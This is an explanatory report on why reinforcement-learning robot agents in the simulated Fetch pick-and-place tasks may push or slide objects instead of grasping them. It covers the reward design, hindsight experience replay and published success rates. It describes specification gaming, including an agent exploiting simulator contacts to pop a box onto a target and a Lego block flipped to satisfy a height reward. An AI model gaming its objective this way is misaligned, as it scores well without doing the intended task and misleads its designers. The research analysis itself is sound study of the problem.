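# Pushing and sliding instead of grasping in simulated pick-and-place tasks

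## The task, the reward and the ways to move an object

Pick-and-place is a basic job for a robot arm, which grasps an object, carries it, and leaves or holds it at a given position. Researchers who want a robot to learn this by trial and error usually start in a simulator, where failed attempts have little consequence. They must express the task as a formula that a computer can use to score every moment of every attempt. In many simulated tasks, the formula uses only the object's position and its goal position. The robot must therefore lift the object to score when the goal is in the air, but when the goal is on the table, it can push the object there without picking it up and may score just as well or better.

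In this report, pushing means moving an object by contact without holding it, and includes shoving, rolling and dragging it along the table. Sliding means moving an object over a surface, especially by striking it so that it keeps moving on its own until friction stops it. Engineers want both skills in some settings, but in a pick-and-place task they are a problem, mainly because they can let a robot score highly without being able to grasp.

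Much of the evidence comes from the Fetch tasks, a set of simulated exercises that OpenAI developed in 2017 and released in 2018. Researchers still use them. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses Fetch pick-and-place as one of its tests and counts an attempt as a success if the object ends up within 5 cm of the goal.

### The simulated scene

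The robot is a virtual copy of Fetch, a real robot that has a seven-jointed arm and a gripper with two parallel fingers. Its base is fixed in front of a table, and a small block rests on the table within reach. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates how the arm, block and table move and collide.

The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the tasks, describes the starting layout on its reference page, *Pick And Place*. The gripper starts 13.5 cm higher than the block. The block is placed at random within 15 cm of the gripper along each horizontal axis, but at a straight-line horizontal distance of at least 10 cm. For each attempt, the simulator draws a new goal position from the same 30 cm square around the gripper's starting position, either at the height of a block resting on the table (a table goal) or higher (an air goal).

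The robot's controller issues a set of four numbers 25 times per simulated second. Three of them shift the gripper a short distance in space, and the fourth opens or closes the fingers. An attempt lasts 50 such steps, or two simulated seconds. The simulator does not stop early when the block reaches the goal, so the robot has to keep it there until time runs out.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a controller for these tasks. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out its vocabulary in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A learner, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. One complete attempt is an episode, and in the simplest case the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is its learned rule for turning observations into actions, and training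 adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the original Fetch tasks in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They trained goal-conditioned policies because a robot that could bring a block to only one spot would be of little use. Such a policy receives the goal position as an input, along with the positions of the gripper and the block. A single neural network then learns to reach every goal in the range, and what it learns from one goal can help it reach nearby ones.

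### What the Fetch reward measures

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, gave all the public Fetch tasks the same default reward. For the tasks with an object, at each step it is

r = 0 if |object − goal| < 5 cm, and r = −1 otherwise.

The vertical bars stand for the straight-line distance between the object and the goal position, and 5 cm is the tolerance. A reward like this one, with only two values, is called sparse. The tasks also come with a dense version, in which the reward is the negative distance. The best possible return is close to 0, and an agent that never gets the block to the goal receives −1 fifty times.

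The formula has no term for the gripper, for contact between the fingers and the block, or for the route the block took. In the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the reward function takes the achieved position, the desired position, and a container for any additional information. A designer could put a grasp sensor's reading in that container, but the standard Fetch reward needs only the two positions. Two episodes in which the block is within tolerance at the same steps therefore earn the same return, even if the robot carried the block in one and knocked it across the table in the other.

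An agent can earn full reward even by moving an object in a physically impossible way. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' pushing task, the agent learned to press the box into the table, which was possible because MuJoCo's soft contacts let objects overlap slightly. The contact forces then pushed the box out again, onto the target. The researchers had to add a penalty on the squared depth of penetration to stop this.

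Sutton and Barto's advice supports the basic design. They recommend using the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", since an agent rewarded for subgoals may achieve them without reaching the real goal. This works well when the designer cares only about the outcome, but it gives less guidance when the designer also cares about the method, as with a researcher who needs a robot that can grasp. Their example of a pick-and-place robot uses a reward of +1 for each object "successfully picked up and placed", which assumes there is a way to detect that the object was picked up.

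### A worked example

Suppose two policies can both move a block to a goal on the table. One lowers closed fingers behind the block and pushes it to within tolerance of the goal in 12 steps. The other opens the fingers, lowers them around the block, closes them and carries the block to the goal in 20 steps. These step counts are illustrative, not measured. In a 50-step episode, with a reward of −1 per step until the block reaches the goal and 0 afterwards, the push has a return of −12 and the grasp has a return of −20. Both episodes end with the block at the goal, so a success rate would not distinguish them, but training favours the push because its return is higher.

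If the goal is raised by 20 cm and nothing else changes, a block on the table stays at least 20 cm from the goal wherever the agent pushes it, so pushing earns −1 at every step. Carrying the block up takes a little longer than carrying it across, say 25 steps.

| Behaviour | Table goal | Same goal, 20 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the table | −12 | −50 |
| Grasp and carry | −20 | −25 |
| Leave the block alone | −50 | −50 |

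The ranking reverses although the reward formula is unchanged. A smaller rise in the goal would not have been enough. With a tolerance of 5 cm, a block on the table still counts as reaching a goal 4 cm above its resting height if it is within 3 cm of the goal horizontally. Pushing stops working altogether only when the goal is more than 5 cm above the block's resting height.

In practice, most algorithms discount later rewards slightly. Andrychowicz and colleagues multiplied each successive reward by a further factor of 0.98, which changes the example's totals from −12 and −20 to about −10.8 and −16.6 but leaves their order the same.

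The example assumes that the push is faster. A pushing gripper has to get behind the block, on the side away from the goal, which can mean going around it first. It can also overshoot, and a block that slides through the 5 cm zone and stops beyond it earns 0 for only a step or two. For some starting positions, a quick grasp may well earn more. The formula contains no bonus for grasping, so a grasp earns more only when it gets the block to the goal sooner or keeps it there more reliably.

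In *SAC + HER on FetchPickAndPlace-v4*, the developer hhmm1122 published an agent that succeeded in every one of at least 30 test episodes, with a mean return of about −9.7. Trained agents can therefore be quicker than either policy in the example. The mean return does not show how the agent moved the block to any particular table goal.

### FetchPush and FetchSlide

In two related tasks with the same reward, the robot is meant to move the object without grasping it. In FetchPush, the simulator locks the gripper closed and samples goals only on the table. The fourth number of the action, which would otherwise control the fingers, has no effect. Plappert and colleagues report that the learned behaviour is usually a mixture of pushing and rolling.

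FetchSlide replaces the block with a puck and the ordinary table with a long, slippery one. The goal lies outside the robot's reach, so the agent has to hit the puck with the right force for friction to stop it there. The fingers stay locked here too because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Slide*, the robot does not need to grasp the puck.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Push*, FetchPush has the same starting area for the block as the pick-and-place task, the same square of table for goals, and the same 5 cm tolerance. A policy that has mastered FetchPush should therefore also do well on the pick-and-place task's table goals, as long as something keeps the fingers shut. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained agents that solved their pushing task almost perfectly, so an agent can clearly learn to reach table goals without grasping. Whether an agent with working fingers will choose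 to push depends partly on how it learns.

### Hindsight experience replay

An untrained agent can learn almost nothing from a sparse reward. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* illustrates this with FetchSlide, where the first attempts nearly always miss. Every step of a miss earns −1, so the agent can't tell from the reward which actions were better. Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by treating a miss as a successful attempt at a different goal.

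Suppose the goal is on the table, 20 cm to the right of the block. The untrained agent waves its arm about and happens to push the block straight ahead by 2 cm per step from step 25 through step 28, leaving it 8 cm from where it started. HER handles this attempt as follows.

1. The algorithm stores all 50 steps in a memory, the replay buffer, with the original goal. The block never came within 5 cm of that goal, so every step has a reward of −1 and the return is −50.
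2. It picks a substitute goal from what actually happened. The simplest choice is the final position of the block, 8 cm ahead of its start.
3. It recalculates the reward of every step for the substitute goal. After step 26 the block has moved 4 cm and is 4 cm from its final position, which is within tolerance. The first 25 steps keep their −1, the other 25 now have 0, and the return is −25.
4. It stores the 50 steps a second time, with the substitute goal and the new rewards.
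5. It draws random samples from the buffer, which now holds both versions, and uses them to improve the policy.

The arm's movements are identical in both versions, and only the goal and the rewards differ. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but the same actions would move the block in the same way whatever the goal. The method requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions other than those its current policy would choose. It also requires a reward that the software can recalculate for any goal, which is one practical reason to base the reward on two positions and little else.

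Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried other substitutes and got the best results by replaying each step with four or eight positions that the block reached later in the same episode. DDPG, the learning algorithm they used, could not solve pushing, sliding or pick-and-place on its own, but with HER it solved all three almost perfectly.

HER takes its substitute goals from positions the block reached, so if the block never leaves the table during an episode, every substitute goal is at table height. An accidental nudge then becomes a successful example of pushing, but successful examples of lifting enter the buffer only after the agent has lifted something, by luck or with help.

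### Three reasons why an agent may push

When a robot pushes an object in a pick-and-place task, quite different things can be happening, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

Pushing may be optimal under the reward, as with the table goal in the worked example, where the push earns −12 and the grasp −20. More training will not help in this case, and a better algorithm would only find the push more reliably. The designer has to change the reward or the goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the goals by placing every pick-and-place target in the air.

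Pushing may be easier to discover than grasping. An arm that moves at random will eventually bump into a block. To lift the block, it has to open its fingers, lower them on either side of the block, close them and rise without letting go, and under a sparse reward none of these steps brings any reward by itself. The agent may then settle on pushing before it has ever grasped the block, even where grasping would bring as much reward or more. Demonstrations or more varied exploration can help without changing the reward.

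In OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation*, the company's researchers recall trying for months to get conventional algorithms to learn pick-and-place, without success, before they developed HER. This shows that the task was hard, but not that grasping was the hard part, because DDPG without HER also failed at pushing. A better comparison would use the same algorithm for both skills and check whether it learns pushing or grasping first, or learns either without assistance.

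Learning may also stall at pushing, which solves only part of the task. Suppose that half the goals are on the table and half are 20 cm above it. Using the returns in the table above, an agent that always pushes averages −31, one that always grasps averages −22.5, and one that pushes to table goals and grasps for air goals averages −18.5. The pushing agent would therefore gain a lot by learning to grasp. But its incomplete attempts at grasping may lower its return on table goals without raising it on air goals, in which case small policy changes lead back to pushing. The typical sign is a success rate that levels off near the share of goals that pushing can reach.

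These explanations can overlap. An agent may find pushing first because it is easy, then keep pushing because it is optimal. They also lead to different predictions, so they can be tested. If pushing is optimal, an agent that already knows how to grasp should gradually shift to pushing as training continues. If pushing was only easier to find, the same agent should keep grasping. If learning had stalled, a few successful lifts should be enough to restart it, and return should clearly rise.

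### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function.

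Krakovna and colleagues describe a robotics example in which an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the "specification", along with the reward formula. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson in *AI Finds A Way* from a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly. They argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently, so the reward and the environment have to be examined together. The worked example illustrates this with a single number, the height of the goal.

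Pushing meets the high-score half of the test only when the goal is on the table. When the goal is in the air, pushing earns −50, and an agent that keeps pushing has simply failed at the task.

The other half of the test, what the developers intended, is hard to settle because descriptions of the task differ. Plappert and colleagues wrote that the task is "to grasp a box and move it to the target location", on the table or in the air. The Farama Foundation's *Fetch*, an overview of the tasks, also has the robot pick up a box "using its gripper", and puts the goal above the table. But the foundation's detailed page for the same task asks only that the robot move a block to a target position on the table or in mid-air. Pushing the block to a goal on the table is a good solution unless grasping was part of the task, in which case it is gaming. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no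 objective way to tell undesirable solutions from welcome novel ones. They add that whether the agent used a loophole does not matter to someone who is only testing a learning algorithm. It does matter to someone who wants a real robot to pick things up using the policy.

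## OpenAI's 2017 experiment: every pick-and-place goal in the air

Andrychowicz and colleagues, who published their paper in July 2017, wanted a robot that could pick things up, and they ran their pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot as well as in the simulator. In their pushing task, they locked the robot's fingers and put the goals on the table. For pick-and-place, they freed the fingers and raised every goal above the table, so that pushing the box would earn nothing. They explain in an appendix that they did this "to force the robot to grasp (and not just push)". This made the task so hard to learn that they had to give the agent a head start.

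### The height of the goals

For each episode, the researchers drew the goal's horizontal position from the same 30 cm square in which the box started, and its height uniformly between 10 and 45 cm. In their tests, an episode succeeded if the 5 cm wide box finished less than 7 cm from the goal.

Pushing cannot succeed with these numbers, though the margin may be small. If the box is a cube, its centre is 2.5 cm above the table when it lies flat. If heights are measured from the table top, the lowest possible goal is then 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 cm away even when the box is directly beneath it, which is half a centimetre too far. If the researchers instead measured from the centre of a resting box, the gap is 10 cm and the margin is 3 cm.

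With the smaller margin, a tipped box could just qualify. Tilting a 5 cm cube about one edge by an angle θ puts its centre at a height of

h = 2.5 (cos θ + sin θ) cm,

which peaks at about 3.5 cm when θ is 45°. A cube standing on one corner gets its centre up to about 4.3 cm, which is within 7 cm of a goal directly above it at any height below 11.3 cm. Fewer than 4 percent of the goals are that low, and the robot would have to be propping the box up in the right spot when the episode ended. Even this loophole closes with a tolerance of 5 cm, the value that Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used when they rebuilt the task a few months later.

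A goal in the air forces the robot to lift the box, but not necessarily to grasp it. However, scooping would be difficult because the researchers kept the gripper's orientation fixed, and a toss would need almost perfect timing because they judged success at the end of the episode. The obvious way to hold the box 20 or 40 cm above a table is to squeeze it between the fingers. A high success rate is therefore good evidence of grasping, which it would not be if the goals lay on the table.

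### One recorded grasp

Because the goals were in the air, the agent had no easier way to succeed while it was learning to grasp. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recorded a single simulator state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from that state. In a footnote to the December 2017 conference version, they report that they could not train any policy for this task without starting episodes this way.

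According to the appendix, training ran for 200 epochs of 50 cycles, with 16 episodes per cycle. About 80,000 of those 160,000 episodes began with the box in the gripper. This head start gave the agent experience of holding a box, but the recording contained no movements, so the agent still had to learn how to lower the open fingers around a box and close them.

Nair and colleagues provide a check on the footnote. They kept the air goals, the sparse reward and the random starting position of the box but left out the recorded state, and their HER baseline failed every time. Four of the five researchers also worked on the HER paper, so this is not an independent replication, but it adds a published learning curve to the footnote's remark.

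Starting from a grasp also takes away some of HER's appeal. Andrychowicz and colleagues count it as an advantage that HER, unlike a hand-made curriculum, needs no control over the states in which episodes begin, but their pick-and-place result relied on that control. This is easy in a simulator, where a program can place the box between the fingers, but on a real robot somebody would have to put it there thousands of times. In *MaMiC*, a paper on training robots with gradually harder goals, Tomar, Sathuluri and Ravindran (2019) object to starting from solved or partly solved states for a similar reason. They argue that the environment should decide where an episode starts, and they excluded solved and partly solved starts from their own experiments.

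### Why the substitute goals stay on the table

HER was meant to make learning from sparse rewards possible, but it fails here because its substitute goals are all positions the box has already reached.

In an early episode, the goal might be 30 cm above the table, and the arm, moving more or less at random, might knock the box 9 cm to the left. The box stays on the table, so the substitute goal is at table height. After thousands of such episodes, the replay buffer holds many examples of moving a box across the table and none of moving it to a point in the air. In the researchers' best-performing setting, which used four substitute goals for each real one, about four in five training samples would have had a table goal.

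The remaining fifth have air goals but give the agent nothing to work with. DDPG, the underlying algorithm, trains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other, called the critic, estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each possible action, and the policy improves by shifting towards actions that the critic rates more highly. If every reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.98, that sum is

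−1 − 0.98 − 0.98² − … = −1 / (1 − 0.98) = −50

whatever the agent does. An accurate critic would therefore rate all actions equally for air goals, and the policy would have no direction in which to improve.

When the policy receives an air goal, it then has to rely on a kind of extrapolation from pushing. One of its inputs is the goal's position relative to the box. The vertical part of that input is close to zero in the relabelled samples, but between 7.5 and 42.5 cm for the real goals, if the heights start from the table top. No successful example in the buffer connects a large vertical distance with closing the fingers and moving up.

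A lucky lift would supply such an example only if it raised the box by more than the tolerance, because HER would then produce a goal that pushing cannot reach. If the box rises only 3 cm and HER uses that position as the goal, a box on the table directly below is already within tolerance, so the relabelled episode rewards pushing as much as lifting.

*Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) describes an even earlier obstacle. HER's goals are usually based on the object's position, so relabelling has little effect until the agent starts to move the object, which can take many trials. Until then, the substitute goal is the object's starting position, and the agent "succeeds" at every step regardless of its actions.

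Tomar and colleagues point to a more general mismatch between the goals the policy receives during an episode and the goals it learns from afterwards. With air goals only, the agent learns how to push from relabelled episodes but never practises it, because no episode gives it a goal it could reach by pushing. They tested harder versions of pushing and sliding in which the object and the target always started far apart, and HER did not even learn to reach the object. This suggests that the mismatch can stop learning even when the task requires no grasp. For pick-and-place with air goals, Tomar and colleagues say only that a similar mismatch is "conceivable", and they did not measure how much of the failure it accounts for.

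The recorded state fills the gap in the buffer. When an episode starts with the box in the gripper, almost any upward movement with the fingers closed lifts it, and HER can turn the positions it reaches into air goals. The agent can then learn to carry before it has learned to grasp. This should also help in the other half of the episodes, where the box starts on the table. Once the critic has learned that a held box can reach the goal in, say, ten steps, it assigns that state a value of about −9 instead of −50. If the agent later happens to grasp the box from the table, the critic passes part of this higher value back to the actions that led to the grasp. The agent then has to find only the grasp by luck, not the whole sequence up to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues write only that the recorded state makes exploration easier, but this explanation follows from how DDPG and HER work.

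### Results in simulation

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, using the sparse reward, and averaged the success rates. DDPG solved pick-and-place almost perfectly with HER but did not solve it alone. The researchers also gave DDPG a novelty bonus, which shrank each time the agent returned to a similar arrangement of box and target. They tried eleven bonus sizes and four levels of coarseness for judging similarity. The best combination made some progress on the sliding task, but not on pick-and-place.

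The recorded grasp was part of the task's definition, so the methods without HER presumably had it too. If so, neither the recorded grasp nor HER was enough by itself.

| Training method and goals | Half of episodes start from the recorded grasp | No recorded grasp |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG with HER, air goals only | Almost perfect | No policy could be trained |
| DDPG without HER, air goals only | Failed | No result published |
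| DDPG with HER, table and air goals | No result published | Training possible, but no figures |

The right-hand column is less well supported than the left, because the only evidence for it in the 2017 paper is the footnote. Nair and colleagues' failed baseline supports the top entry.

The almost perfect score shows that the agent learned to pick the box up from the table. The researchers mention the recorded state only in connection with training, so the test episodes presumably started with the box on the table. Even if half of the tests had started with the box already grasped, an agent that could carry the box but not pick it up would have scored about 50 percent. Pushing could have added only the few goals low enough for a tipped box to reach.

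Another experiment used the same goal in every episode. HER again did much better than DDPG alone, but it learned more slowly than with varied goals. The researchers therefore recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. A reviewer of the conference submission by Andrychowicz and colleagues doubted that the results supported this recommendation, because the two success rates were for different goals and the single goal might have been especially hard.

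### Ten trials on a physical robot

The researchers then tried a simulator-trained policy on a real Fetch robot. A separate neural network estimated the box's position from an image taken by the robot's head camera. They had trained this network only on simulated images, varying the textures and lighting at random so that it would cope with real ones.

The policy acted in a simulation, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles after every step. At the start of each trial, the researchers placed the simulated box at the real box's estimated position. The system could not detect that the real box was a centimetre or two away from the simulated one, so the fingers had to close in the right place based on that first estimate.

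The first policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed the failures to small errors in the estimated position, since the policy had trained only on exact positions. They retrained it with random noise (standard deviation 1 cm) added to its observations, and the new policy succeeded in all 5 trials.

The robot trials show that the learned grasp was physically possible and did not depend on a quirk of the simulator, like the one that let the pushing agent squeeze a box out of the table. There were too few trials to tell how reliable the grasp was. A policy with a true success rate of 60 percent would succeed in all five trials about 8 percent of the time, so the improvement from 2 to 5 may be partly luck. One of the paper's reviewers found the discussion of the robot result too brief and thought the result did little to support the paper's main ideas. The trials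 add no evidence on the choice between pushing and grasping beyond the simulated tests, because the policy had trained only on goals in the air.

### No run with table goals only

Andrychowicz and colleagues state clearly why they put the goals in the air, but they report no test of the alternative. Such a test would leave the fingers free, put every goal on the table, and count the episodes in which the box leaves the surface. None of the paper's three reviewers asked for one.

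The pushing task is the closest comparison, but its gripper fingers were locked, so the agent could not have grasped the box even if grasping had been better. The two tasks also differed in the recorded state and apparently in the gripper's starting height, which was just above the table for pushing and 20 cm up for pick-and-place. So comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the goals.

The researchers may have written "and not just push" because they had watched an early agent shove the box to its goal and changed the task in response, or because they foresaw that the reward would allow it. In the same appendix, they describe the penetration trick in the pushing task as something the agent learned, but they report no comparable observation about pushing in pick-and-place. This makes foresight somewhat more likely, although they may have left out an early failure that was easy to fix.

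Later work does not seem to fill the gap. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) comes closest. It tests a refinement of HER on the public version of the task, with goals both on the table and in the air, and describes the learned behaviour as "usually a mixture of grasping, slipping, and rolling". If that is accurate, agents with working fingers do sometimes move the box without holding it. But the quote comes from a general description of the task, which gives no count of how often each behaviour occurred or for which goals. An agent could also roll the box by accident while trying to grasp it.

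The case for expecting an agent to push when all the goals are on the table therefore rests on reasoning about the reward and HER. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how often a trained agent would push, or whether it would keep pushing after learning to grasp.

### Mixed goals as a substitute for the recorded grasp

In the same footnote about the recorded state, Andrychowicz and colleagues add that they later found they could train a policy without that state if the goal was "sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air". They give no success rate, no proportion of table goals and no explanation.

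The mismatch that Tomar and colleagues describe suggests an explanation. When some of the real goals are on the table, the agent can earn real reward by using what it has learned from relabelled episodes. It gets better at finding the box and spends more of each episode with its fingers next to it. This makes an accidental grasp more likely, and as soon as one lifts the box higher than the tolerance, HER has its first useful air goal. If this is right, pushing was a step towards grasping, and by removing every goal that pushing could reach, the researchers also removed the agent's best opportunity to practise handling the box.

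## FetchPickAndPlace since 2018: goals on the table and in the air

In February 2018, OpenAI released a public version of the task, FetchPickAndPlace, with the mixture of table and air goals mentioned in the 2017 footnote. An agent can reach slightly more than half of these goals without lifting the block. Trained agents now reach nearly all of them, so they must have learned to lift. The published success rates do not show whether these agents grasp the block or push it when the goal is on the table.

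### What OpenAI changed

Plappert and colleagues call the new pick-and-place task "a bit different" from the 2017 one. They reduced the tolerance from 7 to 5 cm, allowed goals on the table as well as in the air, and dropped the recorded grasp. They say in a footnote that the mix of goals made the recorded grasp unnecessary.

The researchers also published learning curves, which the 2017 footnote had lacked. They trained DDPG with and without HER, five times each, for 50 epochs of 1,900 episodes (4.75 million steps), and ran 190 test episodes after every epoch. The agents with HER clearly did better. They did not repeat the training with the table goals removed, so the curves show that an agent can learn the new task without a recorded grasp, but not which of the changes made this possible.

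### How the simulator draws a goal

The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on the share of goals that are on the table, and the available descriptions disagree about that share. *【openai_ros】10*, a blog copy of a robotics course unit, reproduces the goal-sampling function from the Fetch code, which works as follows for tasks with an object.

1. Draw a horizontal position at random, up to 15 cm from the gripper's starting position along each axis.
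2. Set the goal's height to that of a block resting on the table.
3. If the task allows air goals, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.5, add a height drawn uniformly between 0 and 45 cm.

The third step leaves each goal exactly at table height with probability 0.5. The course only trains the arm to reach a position, so its task never uses this part of the function, and its author had little reason to change it. Tomar and colleagues describe the same rule in words, with a probability of 0.5 for the table and 0.5 for the air.

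The Farama Foundation documents a different rule for the version it maintains. According to its reference page, the simulator sets the goal's height by adding a uniform random offset of 0 to 45 cm to the resting height of 42 cm above the floor. The page does not mention a coin toss. Taken literally, this rule would put almost every goal at least slightly above the table. The foundation's list of changes for versions 2 and 3 includes a new interface to the physics engine and a bug in resetting the environment, but no change to the goals. Most likely, the documentation just leaves out the coin toss.

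The success rates of agents that learned almost nothing can help check which rule sets the goals. *ACDC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training methods on version 1 of the task, including two without HER. Even an agent that never touches the block sometimes succeeds, because some goals are within 5 cm of the block's starting position. Given the documented starting positions, this should happen for about 6.9 percent of table goals, but for only 0.5 percent of goals whose height is drawn uniformly between 0 and 45 cm. An idle agent should therefore score about 3.7 percent under the coin-toss rule and 0.5 percent under the documented one.

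One of the two methods was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that researchers often use in place of DDPG. Without HER, SAC scored 7 percent on FetchPush, where all goals are on the table, and 3 percent on pick-and-place. Both figures are close to what an idle agent would get under the coin-toss rule. DDPG without HER scored 9 and 7 percent on the same tasks. Under the documented rule, only about 11 percent of pick-and-place goals would be low enough to reach by pushing, so DDPG would have had to reach well over half of them to score 7 percent. That is hard to believe of an agent that scored only 9 percent on FetchPush, so the coin-toss rule is almost certainly right, at least for version 1.

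### How many goals pushing can reach

Suppose an agent can push the block directly beneath any goal but never lifts it. It succeeds on every table goal, and on air goals no more than 5 cm above the block's resting height. Under the coin-toss rule, its success rate is

0.5 + 0.5 × 5/45 = 55.6%.

If every goal had a uniform height, as in the documentation, the same agent would score only 5/45, or 11.1 percent.

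Real pushes are less accurate. If the block stops at a horizontal distance of e cm from the goal, the goal can be at most

h = √(25 − e²) cm

above the block before it is out of tolerance. Replacing the 5 in the numerator with h gives the following success rates.

| Horizontal error | Highest goal still within tolerance | Success, coin-toss rule | Success, documented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 5.0 cm | 55.6% | 11.1% |
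| 3 cm | 4.0 cm | 54.4% | 8.9% |
| 4 cm | 3.0 cm | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| 4.9 cm | 1.0 cm | 51.1% | 2.2% |
| Spread evenly over a circle of radius 5 cm | 3.3 cm on average | 53.7% | 7.4% |

Under the coin-toss rule, table goals make up most of a pushing agent's score, so accuracy hardly matters as long as the block ends up within 5 cm of the goal. Pushes that miss by more than that fail at every height. An agent that misses by this much on one push in ten would lose a tenth of its score, for example falling from 55.6 to 50 percent.

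An average success rate may therefore not show whether an agent ever lifts the block. An agent that scores 55 percent may push the block almost perfectly to goals on the table and fail on every goal in the air, or it may grasp the block every time but drop it in 45 percent of episodes, whatever the height of the goal. Under the documented rule, a score of 55 percent would mean that the agent lifted the block successfully for about half of the goals that require it, so someone who relied on the documentation would badly misjudge an agent that only pushes.

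### Table goals as an easier first stage

Plappert and colleagues do not explain why table goals made the recorded grasp unnecessary. The account of pushing as a step towards grasping depends on several things happening, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The agent first has to learn to push, and there is strong evidence that it can learn this with HER. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DDPG with HER succeeded in 99 percent of FetchPush episodes.

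The next step is an accidental lift. A pushing agent's fingers are often beside the block, and they move partly at random because the training algorithm adds noise to make the agent explore. In *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, Luu and Yoo used settings typical of this kind of training. They replaced about 30 percent of the agent's actions with completely random ones and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sooner or later, the fingers should happen to close around the block just before the arm moves up. This part of the account is conjecture. None of the papers discussed here counts such lifts or compares how often they happen with and without table goals.

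Suppose the agent lifts the block by accident, and at step 40 the block is 12 cm above its resting height. HER can use that position as the goal for the earlier steps, in which the gripper came down and closed. The agent then gets examples of a whole successful pick-up, even if the real goal was on the table.

From there, the agent can learn to lift the block higher in small steps. Each extra centimetre of lift brings another 1/45 of the air goals within tolerance, which adds about 1.1 percentage points to the overall success rate. The reward for each goal is still all or nothing, but the agent's average score over many goals rises gradually with the height it can reach.

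This gradual rise probably doesn't explain the improvement over 2017, because the 2017 task had almost the same one. A lift of at most 3 cm was also enough to bring that task's lowest goals within tolerance, yet the researchers could not train an agent without the recorded grasp. The smaller tolerance in 2018 may have helped a little. An accidental lift of 6 cm gives HER a useful air goal in the 2018 task, but not with the 2017 tolerance of 7 cm. Table goals remain the most plausible cause of the improvement, though a proper test would vary their share and keep everything else fixed.

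### Do agents learn to push first?

If an agent mastered pushing before it began to lift, its success rate should climb to about 56 percent, level off, and then climb again. Luu and Yoo compared plain HER with four variants that replay some stored experiences more often than others, and they report how many steps the agents needed to reach certain success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Pick-and-place, 50% | Pick-and-place, 75% | FetchPush, 95% |
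|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HER | 585,000 | 750,000 | 925,000 |
| Prioritised single steps | 375,000 | 480,000 | 515,000 |
| Maximum-entropy prioritisation | 470,000 | 585,000 | 370,000 |
| Energy-based prioritisation | 220,000 | 270,000 | 225,000 |
| Hindsight goal ranking | 220,000 | 260,000 | 190,000 |

Learning on pick-and-place shows no sign of a long pause between 50 and 75 percent success. With plain HER, the agent made that improvement in 165,000 steps, or 3,300 episodes. The same improvement took 190,000 steps in FetchPush, where the agent never had to lift anything. The best variant needed only 40,000 steps on pick-and-place.

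The figures are also some evidence of the order in which the agents learned the skills. An agent that only pushes must reach 90 percent of the goals that pushing can reach to score 50 percent overall. In the last three rows of the table, the FetchPush agents were already at or close to 95 percent by the time the pick-and-place agents reached 50, which fits the idea that pushing comes first. But with plain HER, the FetchPush agent had only just passed 50 percent when the pick-and-place agent reached 50. The pick-and-place agent either had learned to push much sooner or was already lifting the block for some of the goals.

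This evidence is only indirect, because the agents were learning separate tasks and the pushing agents had their fingers locked. Averaging can also hide pauses, since the average of five runs may rise smoothly even if each run levels off at a different time.

The energy-based method favours episodes in which the object gained more energy, including accidental lifts, since lifting a block increases its potential energy. But its advantage can't come only from replaying those lifts, because it helped even more in FetchPush than in pick-and-place. Luu and Yoo found that it reduced the training needed to reach 50 percent from 585,000 to 220,000 steps on pick-and-place, and from 565,000 to 145,000 steps on FetchPush.

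One run might also get stuck at pushing permanently without anyone noticing. Plappert and colleagues plot the median of five runs, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. As percentiles are usually calculated, that band extends from the second-lowest run to the second-highest, so it would leave out a single run that never learned to lift. An average with a standard deviation would show such a run more clearly. If four runs scored 98 percent and the fifth stayed at 56, the average would be about 90 percent and the standard deviation 17 points. For DDPG with HER, Wang and colleagues report an average of 88 percent and a standard deviation of only 2 points. If this measures the spread between runs, none of them can have been stuck at pushing.

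### How much lifting the success rates require

A high enough score does prove that an agent lifts. Pushing can account for at most 55.6 percentage points of the total, so if the overall success rate is S, the agent must succeed on at least

(S − 0.556) / 0.444

of the goals that are out of pushing's reach. The true share will be higher if the agent fails on any of the lower goals.

| Agent | Source | Task version | Overall success | Minimum success on goals that require lifting |
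|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG + HER with ACDC | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| DDPG + HER | Luu and Yoo | 1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| DDPG + HER | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| SAC + HER | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 87% | 71% |
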